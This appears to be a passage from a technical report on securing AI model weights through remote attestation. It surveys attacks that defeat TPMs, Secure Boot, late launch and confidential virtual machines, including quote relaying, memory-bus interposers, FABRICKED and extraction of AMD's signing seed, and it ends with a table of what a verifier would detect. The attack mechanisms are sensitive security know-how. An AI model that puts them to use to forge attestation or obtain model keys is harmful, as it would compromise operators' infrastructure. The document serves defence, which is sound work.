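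This attack needs root but no physical access. Its one trace is an increase in the restart counter in the quote. If the intruder hides the reset behind a planned restart, the counter rises by two instead of one, so the verifier should compare the increase with the exact number of restarts the operator ordered. If the processor measured the first firmware code, PCR 0 started at 4, and software probably can't reproduce that starting value after a reset.

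#### Extracting a firmware TPM's keys

A firmware TPM runs inside the processor package, so it has no exposed wires to tap, but it depends on the security of the small processor that runs it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) notes that researchers have compromised firmware TPMs on consumer AMD processors by disturbing the processor's voltage at precise moments. The attacker normally has to open the case.

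An attacker who extracts a TPM's attestation key can sign a quote with any PCR values, and the verifier can't distinguish it from a real one. The attacker can also decrypt anything sealed to that TPM.

#### Relaying a quote from a healthy server

An intruder on server A can also get a quote from a healthy server, B, instead of tampering with A's TPM. When the verifier sends A a nonce, the intruder forwards it to B and returns B's quote. The quote is fresh and its PCR values are correct, but it describes the wrong machine. The intruder needs only control over A and a way to request quotes from B.

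A compromised server A can forward the verifier's nonce to a healthy machine B and return B's quote as its own. The nonce doesn't prevent this, but if the operator recorded A's endorsement key on delivery, the quote fails verification because B's TPM signed it. Someone with physical access could still move A's TPM to a healthy machine, or run wires from it to one.

Programs in a hardware-protected enclave have the same problem, because the verifier needs to know that the TPM and the enclave are in the same machine. Sasaki and colleagues solve this with a key that only enclaves on the same processor can derive. One enclave encrypts the verifier's nonce before it goes into the TPM evidence, and the enclave that the verifier contacted has to decrypt it. If the evidence comes from another server, the keys differ and decryption fails.

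### Hardware that checks the firmware first

If the first firmware code can't be trusted to measure itself, something outside the flash chip has to check it. Intel Boot Guard and HP's Sure Start do this before the firmware runs. AMD's equivalent is Platform Secure Boot, which is separate from UEFI Secure Boot. The manufacturer permanently stores the hash of its public key in the processor by blowing fuses, and the processor accepts only firmware signed with the matching private key.

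According to Shen and Qin, most motherboard manufacturers leave Platform Secure Boot unconfigured. One likely reason is that configuring it sets fuses that tie the processor to one manufacturer's boards, so the owner can't reuse the processor in another manufacturer's board. An operator should ask whether it is configured before buying servers, because a server without it can pass every Linux check and still accept any firmware that somebody writes to its flash chip.

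Some servers have a separate root-of-trust chip. Google's Titan, for example, checks the firmware before it lets the main processor start. Such a chip can also check the BMC's firmware, which Boot Guard doesn't, and can give a verifier signed measurements of both sets of firmware.

A hardware check accepts any firmware with a valid signature, including old versions with known flaws, unless it also enforces a minimum version. It also doesn't prevent LogoFAIL, which uses a malicious boot logo image to attack genuine firmware. The checking code can also have flaws. In 2025, Binarly reported that an attacker with administrator access to the BMC on some Supermicro boards could install altered BMC firmware despite the board's root-of-trust feature.

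### Late launch: measuring again after the firmware

Late launch lets the firmware run without trusting it. Once the firmware has finished, the processor returns to a known state and starts a new chain of measurements. Intel's version is called Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), and AMD's uses the SKINIT instruction.

Secure Launch is a project to support this directly in Linux. On an Intel server, it works as follows:

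1. The firmware and GRUB start normally. GRUB loads the kernel, the initrd and a small module that Intel has signed.
2. The start-up code runs a special processor instruction. The processor clears a separate group of registers, PCRs 17 to 22, then checks and measures Intel's module.
3. Intel's module measures the kernel and passes control to it.
4. The kernel measures the initrd, the command line and other start-up settings before using them.

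PCRs 17 to 22 hold all ones when the server turns on, and only a late launch sets them to zero. Altered firmware can extend them but can't produce the values that a real launch of the approved kernel would. A verifier that checks these registers can therefore detect an altered kernel even if the firmware forged PCRs 0 to 7.

#### Firmware that keeps running

After the launch, Linux still calls some of the firmware's functions, known as runtime services, to change settings such as the boot order. These functions run with the kernel's privileges. In February 2026, the kernel developer Ard Biesheuvel asked whether an exploit hidden in them would defeat late launch entirely. Daniel Smith, who leads the work, agreed that the kernel should be able to measure this code.

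Smith was more concerned about the firmware code that runs in system management mode. This code can interrupt the kernel at any time and has more privileges than the kernel. Newer Intel systems can restrict what the code can access and report those restrictions, but the kernel has to check the report.

Lutomirski (2026), replying to an earlier version of the patches, suggested turning runtime services off by default. Root could turn them back on, but the kernel would first extend a PCR to record the change. That suits GPU servers well, because they rarely need to change firmware settings while running, and a verifier could reject any server that unexpectedly turned runtime services back on.

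Devices such as network cards and GPUs are another risk because they can write directly to memory. *Secure Launch kernel documentation* (Smith and Philipson, 2026) says that the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach, should always be on and never in passthrough mode. Some operators use passthrough mode to make devices faster, so they would have to test the effect on their GPUs and network cards before turning it off.

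#### Not yet in standard Linux

The sixteenth version of *x86: Secure Launch support for Intel TXT* (Philipson, 2026), posted for review on 15 May, contained 38 patches and supported only Intel TXT. On the project's mailing list, TrenchBoot, AMD support for Linux appeared only as requests for comment. An operator can already use TXT through tboot, a separate program that performs the launch before starting Linux, but its developers declined to support other manufacturers' processors.

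Late launch is therefore most practical for an operator with Intel servers and the staff to maintain tboot or its own kernel. It still depends on the TPM, so a device attached to the TPM's wires remains a threat.

### Confidential virtual machines and virtual TPMs

Confidential virtual machines, such as those using AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX, are meant to stay secure even if the host's firmware and hypervisor are malicious. The processor's signed report covers only the virtual machine's initial state, so a virtual machine that uses IMA and quotes also needs a TPM.

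Cloud providers offer virtual TPMs, which are software that emulates a TPM chip, but often run them on the host, so a malicious host could change the PCR values. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* describes a design that instead runs the virtual TPM inside the confidential VM, at a higher privilege level than the Linux kernel. This prevents both the host and an intruder who takes over the guest's kernel from rewriting the PCRs.

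This virtual TPM creates new keys at every start, so it has no manufacturer's certificate. Instead, the AMD processor's signed report authenticates the TPM by including a hash of its endorsement key. The verifier checks AMD's signature first, then the endorsement key, the attestation key and finally the quote. Because the TPM keeps nothing after a restart, it can't unseal a disk key sealed in an earlier session, so a remote service has to supply the key.

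Every quote in this design depends on the processor's report. An attacker who can forge that report can insert the hash of their own endorsement key, then sign any PCR values and IMA log they like.

#### Memory-bus attacks

In 2025, researchers published several attacks that use an interposer, a small device that somebody plugs in between a memory module and its slot. They exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The encrypted data C depends only on the key K, the memory address a and the data m:

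C = E(K, a, m)

Writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who watches the memory bus can't decrypt the data directly, but can recognise repeated values. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel's older enclaves for consumer processors resisted this kind of attack because their encryption changed with every write. Intel gave up that protection when it increased the amount of memory an enclave could use from 512 MB to 1 TB.

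Two of the attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only with DDR4 memory, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A third, TEE.fail, also works with the newer DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000 (*TEE.fail*, 2026), although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's kernel to place the target data on the memory module that has the interposer.

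The researchers recovered an Intel processor's attestation key by observing a single signing operation. They recognised repeated values in memory, used them to work out a secret number in the signature, and calculated the key from that number. The machine was fully up to date, as Intel's attestation status confirmed.

With the key, they could sign reports for virtual machines that had no protection. They also used the relay attack to present an NVIDIA GPU's attestation from another computer as their own. Their test applications then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without hardware protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor.

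Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope because they need physical access. *TEE Anchor* also points out that closely guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. But a verifier may be unable to tell where a report comes from. If it accepts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to request a model's decryption key over the internet, without entering the data centre.

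The remedy Chuang and colleagues describe is to accept reports only from processors known to be in a secure place. An AI company can do this for its own fleet by recording each processor's identity on delivery, as with TPMs. A company that rents servers needs the provider to confirm where each processor is. Fixing the encryption would need new hardware, since Intel says a microcode update can't change it.

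#### Attacks that need only software

In 2026, researchers also published attacks that require control of the host but not physical access. A dishonest cloud provider has that control, and so does an intruder who has taken over the provider's systems.

The FABRICKED attack on AMD's SEV-SNP needs malicious motherboard firmware and a malicious hypervisor. AMD's processors use a table in memory to record which virtual machine owns each page, and a security processor inside the chip fills in this table at start-up. Schlüter and colleagues found that the firmware could redirect those writes away from the table, and that the security processor continued as if the setup had worked. The host could then read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation report, and none of SEV-SNP's checks detected the attack.

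In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) misled the same security processor from the hypervisor alone by changing the addresses of devices inside the chip. *StackWarp* (2026) describes an attack on the component of AMD processors that tracks a program's stack, its record of unfinished function calls. A malicious host can alter this tracking inside the guest to change what approved code does without changing the code. AMD has released updates for StackWarp that raise the version number in the attestation report, so a verifier can require them.

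Shen and Qin cite 2025 research by Takekoshi and colleagues on ACPI tables, which the host supplies to describe the virtual machine's hardware. These tables can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs, but the initial attestation doesn't cover them. A malicious host could use this gap in the measurements to put its own code into the kernel of a correctly attested guest.

#### Forging reports for any firmware version

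Requiring a minimum version works only if old firmware can't claim to be new. AMD ensures this with a chain of hashes. Each processor has a secret root seed, and the key for signing reports depends on the firmware's version number. In simplified form, the seed for version v − 1 is the hash of the seed for version v:

seed(v − 1) = H(seed(v))

The chain starts with the root seed at version 255. Version 10 firmware receives seed(10). It can calculate seed(9) by hashing seed(10), but to get seed(11) it would have to reverse the hash function. An attacker who compromises version 10 therefore can't sign a report as version 11.

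The root seed gives access to the whole chain. Using only software, Shen and Qin extracted it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They first ran their own code on the security processor through a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021 without technical details. They could then work out the seed because it is stored in fuses that AMD had protected against reading but not properly against writing. An attacker must be able to replace the server's firmware, which Shen and Qin did through the BMC.

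Anyone with the seed can forge a report for every past and future firmware version, so requiring the latest update doesn't help. The attacker needs access only once, perhaps before the server reaches its final owner. The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Milan. A verifier that releases keys to weights should refuse reports from Milan chips unless the operator has controlled the machine since it left the factory.

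### What a verifier would detect

The table assumes that the verifier checks every PCR mentioned above and knows which TPM belongs to which server.

| Attacker's access | Mechanism defeated | Would remote attestation detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Root, and a flawed loader with a valid signature | Secure Boot | Yes, from PCR 4 |
| Root, and a leaked platform key | Secure Boot | Yes, from PCRs 4 and 7 |
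| Root, and a parsing bug in the firmware | Secure Boot and later boot measurements | Often not |
| Ability to rewrite the motherboard's firmware, with no hardware check | All of measured boot | No, if the firmware reports the old digests; late launch can detect an altered kernel |
| Network access to a flawed BMC | Protection of the BMC, and possibly of the firmware | Not without separate measurements of the BMC |
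| Root, on a board that lets software reset the TPM | The PCRs' record of what ran | Only from the restart counter, or from PCR 0 on some machines |
| A device on the TPM's wires | Sealed keys and boot measurements | No |
| Physical access to a processor with a vulnerable firmware TPM | The TPM's keys, and so all its quotes | No |
| Control of one server and quotes from a healthy one | The link between a quote and a server | Yes |
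| A device in a memory slot, and control of the host's kernel | Confidential virtual machines and their reports | Only if the forged report comes from a processor that isn't on the operator's list |
| Control of the host's firmware and hypervisor, on AMD systems vulnerable to FABRICKED | SEV-SNP's memory protection and reports | No |
| Control of the host's firmware on EPYC Milan | The key that signs SEV-SNP reports | No, but the verifier can refuse Milan processors |
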